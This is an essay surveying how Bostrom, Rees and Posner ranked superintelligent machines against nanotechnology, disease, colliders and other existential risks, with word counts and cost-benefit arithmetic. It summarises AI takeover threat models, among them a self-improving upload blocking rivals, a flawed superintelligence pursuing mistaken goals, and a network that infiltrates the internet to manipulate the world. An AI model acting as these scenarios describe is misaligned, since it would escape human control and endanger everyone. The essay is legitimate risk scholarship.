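The first shriek is a takeover by an upload, a person's mind running on a computer. Its owner could make it smarter by running it faster, adding hardware or improving its design. Beyond some point the upload might improve itself, which would be Good's intelligence explosion starting from a human mind. If this happened suddenly, one upload might reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else stayed at roughly the human level. It could then invent new technologies rapidly and, if it wished, stop anyone else from uploading. Bostrom feared that the future would then reflect one selfish individual's preferences.

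This entry has 247 words, nearly three times as many as the superintelligence bang, and it partly supports an assumption about power that the bang leaves unsupported. It makes the assumption plausible only if the self-improvement is fast, because rivals could catch up or intervene if it took decades.

Bostrom describes the second shriek, flawed superintelligence, in only 22 words. A machine takes over and pursues the faulty goals its makers gave it by mistake. The fourth bang has the same cause and differs only in its outcome, since the machine kills everyone in pursuit of its goals instead of leaving some poor and narrow form of posthumanity. Bostrom did not estimate how often the same mistake would lead to each outcome.

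A repressive world government is third. It could arise without any machine, perhaps from mistaken religious or ethical convictions, but Bostrom added that a small group could also form one by controlling the first superintelligence and choosing its goals. The machine would do what its owners wanted, and the harm would come from their values, which the rest of humanity would have to live with.

These three entries total 381 words. Adding the bang entry brings the count to 470 words on disasters involving superhuman intelligence, although 40 of those words concern a world government that does not require it. Nanotechnology still gets more space, but machine intelligence is no longer near the bottom.

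### A footnote on crunches and an appendix on evolution

In a footnote to the list of crunches, Bostrom suggested that a badly programmed superintelligence might leave humanity alive but hold it back indefinitely. He was unsure how to classify this. It would be a crunch only if the machine were too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself; otherwise it would be a shriek. (He wrote "whimper" where he apparently meant "crunch".) This is a doubtful case in a class he thought unlikely, so it adds little to the weight he gave artificial intelligence.

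In the appendix on evolution, Bostrom described the whimper he took most seriously, in which competition gradually eliminates what people value. Biological evolution is slow because human generations are long. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly and redesign themselves without waiting for natural selection, so they could evolve very fast. Those that spent part of their resources on worthwhile but unproductive activities, which he called "hobbies", would be at a disadvantage to those that spent everything on growth.

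The hobbyists' fate depends on property rights. If the law protected their possessions almost perfectly, even across interstellar distances, they would keep what they had while their share of the total shrank. Otherwise, more efficient competitors might take their resources and drive them to extinction. This fear resembles the one that Joy had quoted from Moravec. Like Moravec, Bostrom considered a tax, in his case on the non-hobbyists, but he pointed out that a society that adopted one alone would lose to societies that did not. He concluded that the only reliable protection might be a single authority at the highest level, which he called a singleton.

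In this scenario, disaster can occur even if each competitor does exactly what its makers intended, with no programming mistake and no machine seizing power. Bostrom suggested that the singleton that prevents the disaster could be a democratic world government or "a friendly superintelligence", so machine intelligence appears in the appendix as both a cause of the danger and a possible remedy.

In another footnote, Bostrom called the chance that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate humanity in a conventional war "extremely small", although he said the idea was common in the mass media. He suspected that people judge a future plausible if it resembles stories they know, and that films about heroes who fight off robot warriors are more fun to watch than films in which everyone suddenly dies. He worried instead about machines so far ahead of humans that there would be no war.

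### A middling hazard or the most widespread one

In the list of bangs alone, artificial intelligence comes behind nanotechnology and nuclear war and gets little space. The paper's closing advice fits this reading. Bostrom discussed whether a country might ever be justified in attacking another to prevent extinction, using the example of a state that refused to regulate nanotechnology. He thought a nanotechnic arms race might require a coordinated global strategy even more than nuclear weapons did, and he grouped the evolutionary whimper with that arms race. He proposed no such measure against badly programmed superintelligence, and he recommended developing superintelligence early because it could reduce other risks.

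The other reading starts from the definition of existential risk, which includes outcomes other than extinction. Machine intelligence is the only hazard in all four classes, although its part among the crunches is a footnote. Nuclear war is a bang, or a crunch if some people survive but civilisation never recovers. Repressive world government is both a crunch and a shriek, and both nanotechnology entries are bangs. Since Bostrom gave shrieks substantial probability and put an upload and a flawed superintelligence at the top of that class, the combined risk from superhuman minds could exceed the risk from nanotechnology.

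Nothing in the paper shows that a hazard is more probable because it appears in more classes. A hazard can appear in several classes because its outcome is hard to predict. A virus or bomb mainly kills, whereas a superintelligence might do almost anything, depending on its goals and on who chose them. The count also depends on what one counts as AI. The upload is a human mind, and the owners of the first superintelligence are human tyrants. Without these two, the only AI hazard among the shrieks is the flawed superintelligence, which the paper describes in 22 words.

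The lists therefore support ranking artificial intelligence higher than its fourth place among the bangs suggests, but not above nanotechnology. Bostrom listed nanotechnology as the top bang, gave it the most space and offered his most drastic policy advice about it. He did not rank machine intelligence first among all hazards in 2002, and the reading that he did owes much of its appeal to his 2012 and 2013 papers.

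## Martin Rees in 2003: engineered disease ahead of intelligent machines

In *Our Final Century*, Rees made the order of his worries fairly clear, though he did not number the hazards as Bostrom had a year earlier. He treated nuclear war as the great danger of the twentieth century, engineered disease as the danger about to surpass nuclear war, and superintelligent computers as a possible later threat.

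### The chapters and their length

Rees's *Our Final Hour* (2003), the American edition, has 188 pages before the notes. The bookseller eCampus reproduces its prologue and contents list, with page numbers that show the length of each chapter.

| Chapter | Pages | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Shock | 16 | How new science might change human life, including superintelligent machines |
| The Doomsday Clock | 16 | Nuclear weapons |
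| Post-2000 Threats: Terror and Error | 20 | New means of terror and accident, above all engineered disease |
| Perpetrators and Palliatives | 12 | Who might cause a disaster, and possible safeguards |
| Slowing Science Down? | 16 | Whether to restrain research |
| Baseline Natural Hazards | 10 | Asteroids, earthquakes and eruptions |
| Human Threats to Earth | 16 | The environment |
| Extreme Risks: A Pascalian Wager | 20 | Very unlikely disasters, such as those from physics experiments |
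| The Doomsday Philosophers | 6 | The doomsday argument |
| Three closing chapters | 44 | The future of science, life in the universe and space travel |

No chapter title mentions nanotechnology or intelligent machines. At the head of the first chapter, Rees wrote that a superintelligent machine could be "the last invention humans ever make". Just before this he wrote that science may alter human beings themselves, so he probably gave machines only part of the chapter's 16 pages.

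As with Bostrom's list, the number of pages Rees gave a hazard is a poor guide to how likely he thought it was. The chapter on extreme risks is as long as the one on terror and error, yet he called the physics disasters "exceedingly unlikely". They interested him because they raise the question of who should decide whether to allow a useful experiment that carries a tiny risk of destroying everything.

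His wording is better evidence. In the prologue he wrote that engineered viruses "could" wipe out populations and that new drugs may change human character, and only then that people "may even one day" be threatened by runaway nanomachines or superintelligent computers. He reused much of the prologue in an April 2003 article for Times Higher Education, keeping the viruses and the drugs but leaving out the nanomachines and the computers.

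In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision about the book, Rees called information technology and miniaturisation "benign" and gave them as reasons for optimism, because they could improve people's lives without using more raw materials. He was talking about the environment, so the remark does not contradict his fear of rogue machines, but it suggests that the fear was not foremost in his mind.

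Reviewers of Rees's book emphasized different hazards. The physicist Robert Park, in Issues in Science and Technology's *End of the world?* (2003), thought the book focused mainly on engineered pathogens, nanomachines and superintelligent computers. Universe Today's *Book Review* mentioned environmental disasters, bioterrorism and physics experiments but no intelligent machines. Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, gave the clearest account of Rees's ranking, writing that "bio-error or bio-terror" alarmed him most and that engineered viruses were closer to reality than the other hazards.

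### Why disease came first

Rees based his argument on the growing number of people who could cause a disaster. During the Cold War, only a few leaders could order a nuclear attack. He expected that "perhaps within a decade" some individuals would be able to cause as much harm as the worst terrorist attacks of the time, and he bet $1,000 that biological terror or error would cause a million casualties by 2020. According to a diary item in Times Higher Education, he told a meeting that ordinary people would have power comparable to that of nuclear-armed states in 20 to 25 years. One fanatic with the outlook of a computer-virus writer, he said, could then cause a disaster without an organisation's help.

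This worried him because the risk grows with the number of people able to release a deadly virus, even if each person is no more likely to do so. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing one in any year. If a thousand people have the ability, the chance that at least one of them uses it is about 0.1 per cent a year. If a million people have it, the chance is about 63 per cent.

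Accidents add to the risk, since a well-run laboratory could release a pathogen by mistake. Rees also doubted that governments could prevent misuse. In *The world in 2050 and beyond*, a lecture at Harvard, Rees (2014) said that it is hard to build a hydrogen bomb in secret, whereas millions of people will one day be able to misuse biotechnology. Biologists had agreed in the 1970s to suspend some experiments on recombinant DNA, but their field had since become much larger, more international and more commercial. Rees expected rules on biotechnology to fail somewhere in the world, as drug laws do.

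Rees doubted that the threat of retaliation would do much to prevent a biological attack. He thought extremists with definite political aims would probably avoid using a pathogen, because nobody can predict where it will spread. His "worst nightmare" was a lone environmental fanatic who believed the world had a few billion people too many and so would not care where it spread.

Rees could not make a similar case for superhuman machines, because nobody could say when the necessary advances would come. In 2003 he wrote only that such machines might be a threat "one day". By 2014, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion and its Watson had won a television quiz. But in *Existential Risks* (2014), which shares its main title with Bostrom's paper, Rees wrote that computers could not match a three-year-old at telling a dog from a cat or moving the pieces on a real chessboard.

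Rees also warned that scientists are bad forecasters. The physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in the 1930s, and an earlier Astronomer Royal called space travel "utter bilge" in the 1950s. Both men dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived, so their mistakes support keeping an open mind about intelligent machines more than ranking them low.

According to Campbell's (2003) review of *Our Final Century*, Rees was more concerned about technology that already existed or probably would within 20 years. If it brought civilisation down, people would not have to worry about a takeover by supercomputers or nanomachines, because nobody would get far enough to build them. Campbell called this a "rather dubious comfort". Rees's argument is a good reason to deal with disease first, but it does not show that the machines would be less dangerous if civilisation survived long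 enough to build them.

If Rees had judged intelligent machines the way he judged grey goo, he might have ranked them higher. He thought a grey goo accident was very unlikely but argued, by analogy with Pascal's wager, that its small probability should be multiplied by the number of deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all six billion people then alive means 6,000 expected deaths. Park thought the threat was zero, because bacteria already turn their surroundings into copies of themselves and stop when the local food runs out. That argument would be less reassuring about a superintelligent machine, which could plan how to get more resources. Someone who multiplies probability by deaths might therefore rank such machines above a plague that most people would survive, even if the plague were much more likely.

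Rees's timing for biology was also uncertain. In 2003 he wrote "perhaps within a decade", but in 2017 the University of Bath's *The World in 2050 and Beyond* still placed the concerns about biological error and terror "within 10 or 15 years". Part of his forecast had come closer by then. In 2012, researchers in Wisconsin and the Netherlands had shown that it was surprisingly easy to make an influenza virus both virulent and transmissible, and in October 2014 the American government stopped funding such experiments. But these researchers were professionals in established laboratories, and the lone amateur Rees had predicted had not yet appeared.

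### The fifty-fifty figure

Rees wrote in the prologue that the chance of today's civilisation lasting until 2100 was "no better than fifty-fifty". He explained to Vision that he meant a 50 per cent chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely that everyone would be wiped out. In *The End Is Nigh Maybe*, a Newsweek interview, he told Braiker, "We won't be wiped out". The figure therefore describes the risk of a global catastrophe, which would be existential only if civilisation never recovered.

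Later accounts often turned Rees's 50-50 estimate into a probability of extinction. Mind Matters (2018) reported that Rees had given "humanity" about a 50-50 chance of surviving the century, and the bookseller's description in QBD's *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?* applied the odds to "our species". Bostrom's 2009 essay set Rees's figure beside Leslie's 30 per cent, though Leslie was estimating the chance of extinction. Grayling, in *Apocalypse Now*, first gave humankind about a 50 per cent chance of surviving, then added a qualification about major catastrophes that brought the claim close to what Rees meant.

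The publishers encouraged readers to mistake Rees's odds on civilisation's survival for odds on human extinction. Penguin's *Our Final Century* gives the British subtitle as "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival". CSER's *Our Final Century* (2004), a page on the site of the Cambridge centre that Rees later helped to found, lists one subtitle that asks whether civilisation will survive and another that asks about the human race. Either Rees dropped the question mark from his British title at his publisher's request, or the publisher deleted it. Rees's own prose also contributed to the mistake, because soon after giving the odds he contrasted a future full of complex life with one of "nothing but base matter".

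Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quoted Rees's odds correctly but thought them too gloomy, because he had more faith in human ingenuity once people recognised a problem. Turney called the odds "pretty much guesswork". Rees came close to agreeing when he told Hulme (2017), in *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, that "we can't really calculate it".

Rees never divided his estimate among the hazards. A Reuters story, relayed in Bible Study Tools' *Fear, Apocalypse*, put the odds of an apocalyptic disaster at 50 per cent, up from 20 per cent a century earlier. It listed nuclear terrorism, engineered viruses, "rogue machines" and genetic engineering as the biggest threats, but gave no separate odds for any of them.

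In the Newsweek interview, Rees said that he would make the same sort of assessment if he considered only the nuclear threat. If nuclear weapons alone give a 50 per cent chance of a severe setback, and all other threats together give an independent 20 per cent chance, the total is 60 per cent, which is consistent with his phrase "no better than". Nuclear war could therefore account for most of the figure, although he wrote in the prologue that other threats would overshadow it. The even odds are not evidence that he thought disease more likely than nuclear war, or that he gave intelligent machines any particular probability.

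### Machines that design their successors

Rees's 2003 book heads its first chapter with a version of Good's remark about the last invention. This version leaves out the word "need" and Good's condition that the machine be docile, so it can be read as a promise or a threat.

In 2014 he credited Good and repeated the argument that machines cleverer than people could design better ones. In the May paper he added that they could build "robotic fabricators that could transform the world physically". The machines would then no longer depend on human factories, which answers the objection that a design does nothing until somebody builds it.

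The May paper lists three other dangers. Simple robots might "go rogue", a supercomputer might let its owner dominate international finance, and a network might develop a mind of its own. In the Harvard lecture that November, Rees explained how such a network could do harm. It could get into the internet and the devices connected to it and manipulate the rest of the world. Its goals could be unrelated to human wishes, or people could be an obstacle to them.

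Rees did not say any of this was likely. He reported that the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind thought artificial intelligence already needed guidelines for responsible research. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, he reported, thought such worries were misguided and too remote to matter. Rees hoped robots would remain "idiot savants", very good at a few tasks and incapable of the rest.

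By 2015 he was more definite about where the technology was going. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, a short essay entirely about artificial intelligence, Rees (2015) argued that experts disagreed about "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel". He wrote that few doubted machines would surpass more and more human abilities, but the cautious expected this to take centuries. He now counted himself among those who thought the field needed guidelines. The greater space he gave AI reflects more than fear, since much of the essay is about the distant future and he welcomed the prospect of machine successors.

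In *How soon will robots take over the world?* (2015), Rees was still unwilling to give dates. He said that forecasts of a warmer and more crowded world had become firmer since 2003, but that nobody could predict how technology would develop several decades ahead.

Rees also continued to place engineered disease ahead of intelligent machines. In the Harvard lecture he called the misuse of biology and computer networks "relatively near-term" and discussed intelligent machines in the section on the years beyond 2050. He added that the later trends "should make us even more anxious", which he had not said of machines in the 2003 prologue. In *A Christmas message from Martin Rees*, he again discussed pandemics and engineered viruses before artificial intelligence.

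Rees also did not single out machines as a cause of extinction. In both 2014 texts, after discussing machines, he said that the disasters he had described would be extreme but "strictly speaking not 'existential'". He then asked what could destroy all life, and gave as examples particle accelerator experiments and the first atomic bomb test, which some scientists who worked on it had feared might ignite the atmosphere. However, he added that there were "zero grounds for confidence" that people could survive the worst that future technologies might bring.

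## Richard Posner in 2004: intelligent machines left out of the cost-benefit analysis

Rees had given a single figure for all threats combined. A year later, in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, Posner tried to compare hazards by estimating how likely each was and what it would cost in dollars. He did this for asteroids, a collider accident, climate change and bioterrorism. He also wrote that machines cleverer than people might arrive within decades and turn against humanity, but he made no such estimates for this hazard.

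### Where artificial intelligence sits among the four groups

Posner opens his first chapter, *What are the catastrophic risks, and how catastrophic are they?*, by claiming that an "alarmingly great" number of extreme catastrophes have a more than negligible chance of happening this century. He separates natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts, from man-made ones, which he divides into scientific accidents, other unintended disasters, and intentional disasters such as bioterrorist attacks. Climate change is an unintended disaster but not a scientific accident, because it comes from ordinary economic activity rather than a laboratory.

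Posner grouped artificial intelligence with particle accelerators and nanotechnology as a possible source of scientific accidents. He wrote that because technology causes these risks, slowing it down may be the right response.

Posner grouped disasters by how they would begin, so his groups, like Leslie's headings, don't indicate likelihood. Artificial intelligence also fits its group somewhat loosely. A strangelet accident would happen in one publicly funded machine, which a government could switch off, whereas many companies and countries could build intelligent machines, and an owner might intentionally cause a disaster by using one to harm people.

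### Robots and the twenty-first century's chimpanzees

Posner thought that robots with human intelligence might exist "perhaps some day soon (decades, not centuries, hence)", and that more intelligent ones might follow soon after. He agreed with Kurzweil that a computer that reached the human level would "necessarily roar past it". Humans might then turn out to be "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees". People have little use or regard for chimpanzees, their fellow primates, and robots might have as little for people. Mises Daily's *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a hostile review from a libertarian institute, quotes his list of possible outcomes, in which the robots might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us".

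Posner also wrote that robots need not be conscious or have emotions to be destructive, and that without careful programming they might destroy indiscriminately and turn on their makers. Leslie had doubted that computers would ever be conscious, but on Posner's view people would be no safer if Leslie was right.

These passages appear in *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its author, Luke Muehlhauser, worked in the tradition that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had shaped. He found much of Posner's analysis consistent with theirs but saw one large difference. Posner imagined machines that become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to be "bossed around by a dumber species". Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected no rebellion, but thought a powerful machine would be dangerous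 because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, including the resources people need to live.

The precautions needed depend on whether the danger is rebellion or a badly chosen goal. Keeping machines from becoming self-aware would prevent a rebellion, but a machine without self-awareness can still kill everyone while pursuing the goal it was given, as in Bostrom's example of the calculating machine. Posner's remark about careful programming is closer to the danger of a badly chosen goal, so he seems to have held both views at once.

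Muehlhauser thought Posner had reached his conclusions independently, because Posner seemed to know only Kurzweil's 1999 book and showed no sign of knowing the work of Good, Moravec, Joy, Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Independent agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between people who influenced each other, but Posner's and Joy's fears came partly from the same source. Joy dated his anxiety to a conversation with Kurzweil, and Posner relied on Kurzweil for the crucial step from human to superhuman intelligence.

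### The hazards Posner calculated and the ones he set aside

In *The Big One* (2007), Edward Parson of the University of Michigan writes that Posner outlined several risks in each group and quickly dismissed most of them. Posner considered earthquakes, volcanoes, natural pandemics and the loss of biodiversity too small, and he thought grey goo and superintelligent machines would need decades of scientific advance before they became real threats. This left one hazard in each group: asteroids, strangelets, climate change and bioterrorism.

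In the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner discussed the timing of future dangers in general. He wrote that nobody knows the total risk of disaster today, but that it will be greater in several decades, "so there is time to prepare". He added, "But we must begin." This is a reason to use that time to prepare, and does not explain why he estimated nothing for machines. He also used "decades, not centuries" to mean soon when he described robots, yet treated a few decades as long enough to put off analysing them.

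Muehlhauser wrote that Posner discussed intelligent machines "at some length", whereas the blogger Peter (2005), in *Catastrophe*, was disappointed that he gave them little attention. Both can be right, because Posner described the danger without analysing it. Parson recalls his detailed and affectionate account of *The Matrix*, in which machines enslave humanity, and Mises Daily reports that it had become his favourite film. When Posner presented the book in Washington, he kept to four low-probability catastrophes, according to Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*.

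Peter guessed that another reason for the omission was Posner's expertise in law and economics, since making machines safe looked like an engineering problem that better laws would probably not solve. But finding asteroids is also a technical problem, and Posner supported new telescopes for it. He had also suggested slowing down the technologies that cause scientific accidents, which is a matter for law.

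### From an expected loss to a decision about a collider

The simplest example of Posner's method is in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner, 2006), written soon after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. Posner supposes that such a wave strikes once a century and kills 250,000 people, an average of 2,500 deaths a year. A warning system is worthwhile if its annual cost is less than the annual loss it prevents. Moving everyone away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would cost more than it was worth.

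Posner applied the same reasoning to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which began operating in 2000. Parson gives the figures.

Posner began by valuing human extinction at $600 trillion. He took the six billion people then alive, doubled the number to allow for people who would never be born, and valued each life at $50,000. Economists usually value a life in a rich country at a few million dollars, which they infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks. Posner cut this about a hundredfold for risks below one in a million a year, partly because studies suggest that people tend to ignore them. Parson found none of his reasons persuasive, but pointed out that the cut did little harm here, because a precaution worth taking at $50,000 a life is also worth taking at a higher value.

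Posner assumed a one-in-ten-million chance of a strangelet disaster in each year of operation. He chose a number between two upper limits, which separate groups of physicists had estimated from the fact that cosmic rays have not destroyed the Moon. The limit from CERN, the European physics laboratory, was 1 in 500 million a year, and an early draft from Brookhaven gave 1 in 5 million as its middle figure.

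Multiplying $600 trillion by one in ten million gives an expected loss of $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years when discounted at 3 per cent a year. Posner put the collider's benefits at $250 million a year, which left a gain of about $400 million over its lifetime after subtracting its cost of $1.7 billion. Subtracting the expected loss as well gave a deficit of $100 million, so on these figures the collider was not worth running.

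The result depends heavily on the probability used. With the CERN limit, the expected loss falls from $500 million to $10 million and the collider passes the cost-benefit test. With the lowest of Brookhaven's limits, 1 in 500 billion, the loss falls to $10,000. But the final Brookhaven report had raised its middle figure to 1 in 500,000, which gives an expected loss of about $10 billion. Since this probability is above one in a million, Posner's reason for cutting the value of a life would no longer apply, and restoring that value to $2 million would raise the loss to roughly $400 billion.

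Accounts differ on whether the assumed one-in-ten-million chance of disaster covers the whole decade or each year. The Harvard Crimson applied it to the decade and calculated that the collider would kill an average of 60 people a year. Parson's account applies it to each year, which makes the average 600. On the Crimson's reading, the collider would have shown a profit of about $350 million.

### Running the calculation backwards

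When Posner had no probability he trusted, he used what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divided annual government spending on preventing a disaster by the cost of the disaster. The result is the yearly probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. If the real probability seems much higher, society is probably spending too little.

The idea comes from a 1947 case in which Judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the harm's probability. The table gives the figures that Parson reports or corrects. Its last column shows what Posner or Parson thought the probability might really be.

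| Hazard | Cost of the disaster | Yearly spending | Yearly probability at which they balance | Estimated or assumed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid, 10 km wide | $600 trillion | $4 million | About 1 in 100 million | Similar |
| Asteroid, 2 km wide | $3 quadrillion | $4 million | 1 in 800 million | 1 in 250,000 a year |
| Strangelet | $600 trillion | Nothing, according to Posner | Zero | 1 in 10 million a year (Posner) |
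| Abrupt climate change | $67 trillion, for the United States | $2 billion | 1 in 39,000 | 0.1 per cent to several per cent this century (Parson) |
| Bioterrorism | $1 quadrillion | $2 billion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 a year (Parson's guess) |
| Superintelligent machines | None | None | None | None |

The costs in the second column are a poor basis for ranking hazards by severity because the value of a life varies between disasters. The bioterrorist attack kills 100 million Americans, valued at $7 million each, for a total of $700 trillion, which Posner rounded up to allow for other harm. The smaller asteroid kills 1.5 billion people, valued at $2 million each. Both disasters therefore cost more than human extinction, in which each life is valued at $50,000. Anyone comparing superintelligent machines with bioterrorism on this scale would first have to decide whether the yearly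 probability of a disaster caused by the machines was above or below one in a million, because the value of a life depends on it.

### An illustrative figure for artificial intelligence

Posner gave no probability that intelligent machines would cause human extinction, and nothing in his book supports one figure over another. Brookhaven's middle limit for the collider, 1 in 500,000 a year, adds up to about 0.02 per cent over a century. If machines had a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction during the twenty-first century, a purely illustrative figure, their risk would be fifty times larger. At Posner's dollar value for extinction, the expected loss without discounting would be $6 trillion from machines and $120 billion from the collider.

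Posner expected the collider to run for ten years, so its total risk would be 1 in 50,000 and the gap would be five hundredfold. The Brookhaven figure is also an upper limit that physicists drew from evidence about the Moon, and most experts thought the true risk was extremely small. The 1 per cent figure has no evidence behind it. With Brookhaven's most pessimistic estimate, 1 in 50,000 a year, the gap over a century is only fivefold.

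Posner assumed a one-in-ten-million chance each year that the collider would cause extinction, which comes to one in a million over its ten years. The loss from extinction by machines would have the same dollar value, so a one-in-a-million chance of it would be an equal risk. If the machines caused extinction fifty years later, discounting at 3 per cent would reduce the loss to a little under a quarter of that value, and the chance would have to be about 1 in 230,000 to match the collider's risk.

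If Posner left machines out because their expected cost was smaller, he must have thought the chance was lower than that. He may have, but such a low estimate is hard to reconcile with his belief that superhuman robots might exist within decades and regard people the way people regard chimpanzees.

### Whether the lack of a probability excused the omission

Posner had some reason to leave intelligent machines out of the analysis. Astronomers can count craters and track asteroids, and physicists could at least cite the Moon's survival as evidence about accelerator risks, but nobody had a comparable record for machines that did not exist. Any figure would have been Posner's opinion and would not have made the book more convincing, since reviewers complained about his guesses for other hazards. The Complete Review's page on *Catastrophe* quotes Graham Allison, who wrote in the Washington Post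 that Posner got round the theoretical difficulties by making "heroic but arbitrary assumptions".

Posner did not require a probability for the hazards he included in his analysis. Nobody had a well-founded estimate for a catastrophic bioterrorist attack, and he gave none of his own. He worked backwards from existing spending, which implied a yearly risk of two in a million. He judged the real risk to be much greater and concluded that the country should do more. He also gave no probability for abrupt climate change.

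Posner could have treated intelligent machines the same way. If the world had spent, say, $1 million a year on preventing a disaster with them, a yearly risk of 1 in 600 million would have justified the expense. Readers who thought the risk was higher would have had his usual reason to favor spending more.

Posner himself had described this habit of mind. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes his view that without a historical record "it is difficult for people to take [events] seriously", so they tend to ignore catastrophic risks. He considered this a mistake, and Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, read the book partly as an attempt to correct it, because cost-benefit analysis can make regulators consider dangers they would otherwise dismiss. Stone also noted that Posner offered his proposals for discussion and did not expect immediate action.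 That made a speculative hazard easier to include, since a bad estimate for robots would have started an argument without costing taxpayers anything.

A stronger defence rests on Parson's objection that Posner's backward calculation compares total spending with total expected loss, whereas the right amount to spend depends on how much each further dollar reduces the risk. If doubling the spending halves the probability, the two totals should be equal. If extra spending barely changes the probability, the best amount is much lower. If no measure works, the best amount is zero, however bad the disaster would be.

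In 2004, astronomers could say what a new telescope would find, but it was much less clear what would make a superintelligent machine safer, so someone could reasonably have doubted that spending would help. That doubt does not excuse Posner's selection, however, because he did not address the cost or effectiveness of specific responses to his four chosen hazards either.

Some responses to a risk do not require knowing its probability. Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, argued in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that regulators who do not know the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later, which he compared to buying a financial option. For intelligent machines, this might mean paying for research or monitoring so that governments could still act if the danger became clearer. Posner's proposed centre for assessing catastrophic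 risks could have done some of that work.

### Parson's criticism of the framework

Parson agreed with Posner that all four hazards deserved more effort, but objected that the common method had little to do with that conclusion because Posner developed it thinly and applied it unevenly. He called the framework a sketch "so rough as to be nearly useless". Posner discussed alternatives to ordinary discounting but never used them, and his backward calculation was the only tool he tried on all four hazards. That calculation showed at most that society should do more, without showing how much more or what.

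Posner defended his remedies with arguments particular to each hazard. For climate change, he recommended a tax on emissions and supported it with a simple model of how markets respond over time, but he left out the large literature on what cutting emissions would cost. He argued that bioterrorism justified some restriction of civil liberties, but he did not try to put a dollar value on those liberties. An arithmetic error in the book also turned the climate figure of 1 in 39,000 into 1 in 388,000.

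Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, also thought the book was inconsistent. The Center for Effective Government's introduction to her critique describes it as two books in one, a very fine one on catastrophic risk and the limits of fashionable analysis, and a disappointing one that still relies on that analysis.

Parson's complaint about Posner's definition of catastrophe bears most directly on machines. Posner did not keep to one threshold. The disaster he analysed under climate change was a permanent loss of 20 per cent of economic output, and Parson could not see how that had passed the book's own test for a catastrophe. Such a loss would be enormous, but nearly everyone would survive it and civilisation would continue. Extinction or enslavement by machines would clearly have passed the test, yet it received no calculation. (Posner's view of a gentler fate was equally severe. On a page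 of quotations headed *Richard Posner*, he suggests that turning people into "near-gods" might itself be a form of extinction.)

Posner chose which hazards to analyze before he calculated costs and benefits, and he never did the calculation for intelligent machines. His analysis therefore cannot show that they mattered less than strangelets or climate change. At most, the omission suggests that he thought machines were less urgent, a judgment he based on timing.

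Parson also thought some choices were too fundamental to settle by cost-benefit analysis. The obvious way to remove the strangelet risk is to stop or restrict a branch of physics, and he expected people to decide whether to do so by asking what kind of society they wanted, regardless of the dollar estimates. The same difficulty would arise with intelligent machines if the right response were to slow the technology down, as Posner suggested for scientific accidents in general.

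### Matheny's calculation for asteroids

Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) applied similar reasoning but estimated a much larger loss. Posner had counted one future life for each person alive. Matheny assumed that humanity, if it survived, would have a steady population of ten billion for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. Extinction would then mean the loss of 16 quadrillion years of human life.

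He put the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact in the coming century at one in a million and assumed that a $20 billion defence system would halve it. Multiplying that reduction by the years of life lost in an extinction gives an expected saving of eight billion years of life, at $2.50 each. American health programmes commonly spend more than $100,000 to save one year of life. Even if humanity would die out anyway after a thousand years, the defence system would cost only $4,000 per year of life saved.

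Like Posner, Matheny used asteroids as his example, the hazard with the best evidence about its probability. But his assumptions make the exact probability matter much less. By the $100,000 standard, a $20 billion programme would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by about one in 80 billion. Few people who took superintelligent machines seriously in 2004 could have been confident that safety research would reduce the risk by less than that.

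Someone who accepts Matheny's way of counting therefore has little reason to leave machines out just because there is no precise estimate. But the same calculation would justify spending $20 billion to prevent almost any cause of extinction, provided the money had some tiny chance of working. It supports including machines in a catalogue but doesn't help decide whether to rank them above or below strangelets.

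## The argument that artificial intelligence differs in kind from other hazards

Posner grouped intelligent machines with particle accelerators as technologies that might cause an accident. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that such machines would cause harm in a way that no other hazard could. He made the case in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008), his chapter in the Oxford volume that Bostrom and Cirkovic edited. When he announced a draft in June 2006, he called it the new standard introduction to "Friendly AI", his term for the knowledge needed to build a powerful machine whose goals are good for people.

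At the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that the challenge of smarter-than-human intelligence is "probably the single most dangerous risk we face", but he gave no probability. He expected people to reach such intelligence by building machines, though they might also do so by enhancing human brains. In the draft (Yudkowsky 2006), he admitted that the risk was harder to calculate than that of asteroids or physics experiments, but concluded that this made AI disasters "more worrisome, not less". When a risk is hard to calculate, we can't be confident that it is small, but that is no reason to think it is large.

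Yudkowsky's ranking therefore depends on his claims about how a superintelligent machine would behave. The table compares artificial intelligence with the other hazards on four of these claims, though he made only some of the comparisons himself.

| Hazard | Could it find its own way round obstacles? | Could it grow suddenly? | Could it leave no survivors? | Could an error alone cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
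| Nuclear weapons | No, people plan their use | A war could take hours, but arsenals take years to build | Only if nuclear winter were extreme | Yes, through a false alarm |
| Engineered pathogens | Only by blind mutation | Yes, over weeks or months | Unlikely, since some people usually survive | Yes, through a laboratory leak |
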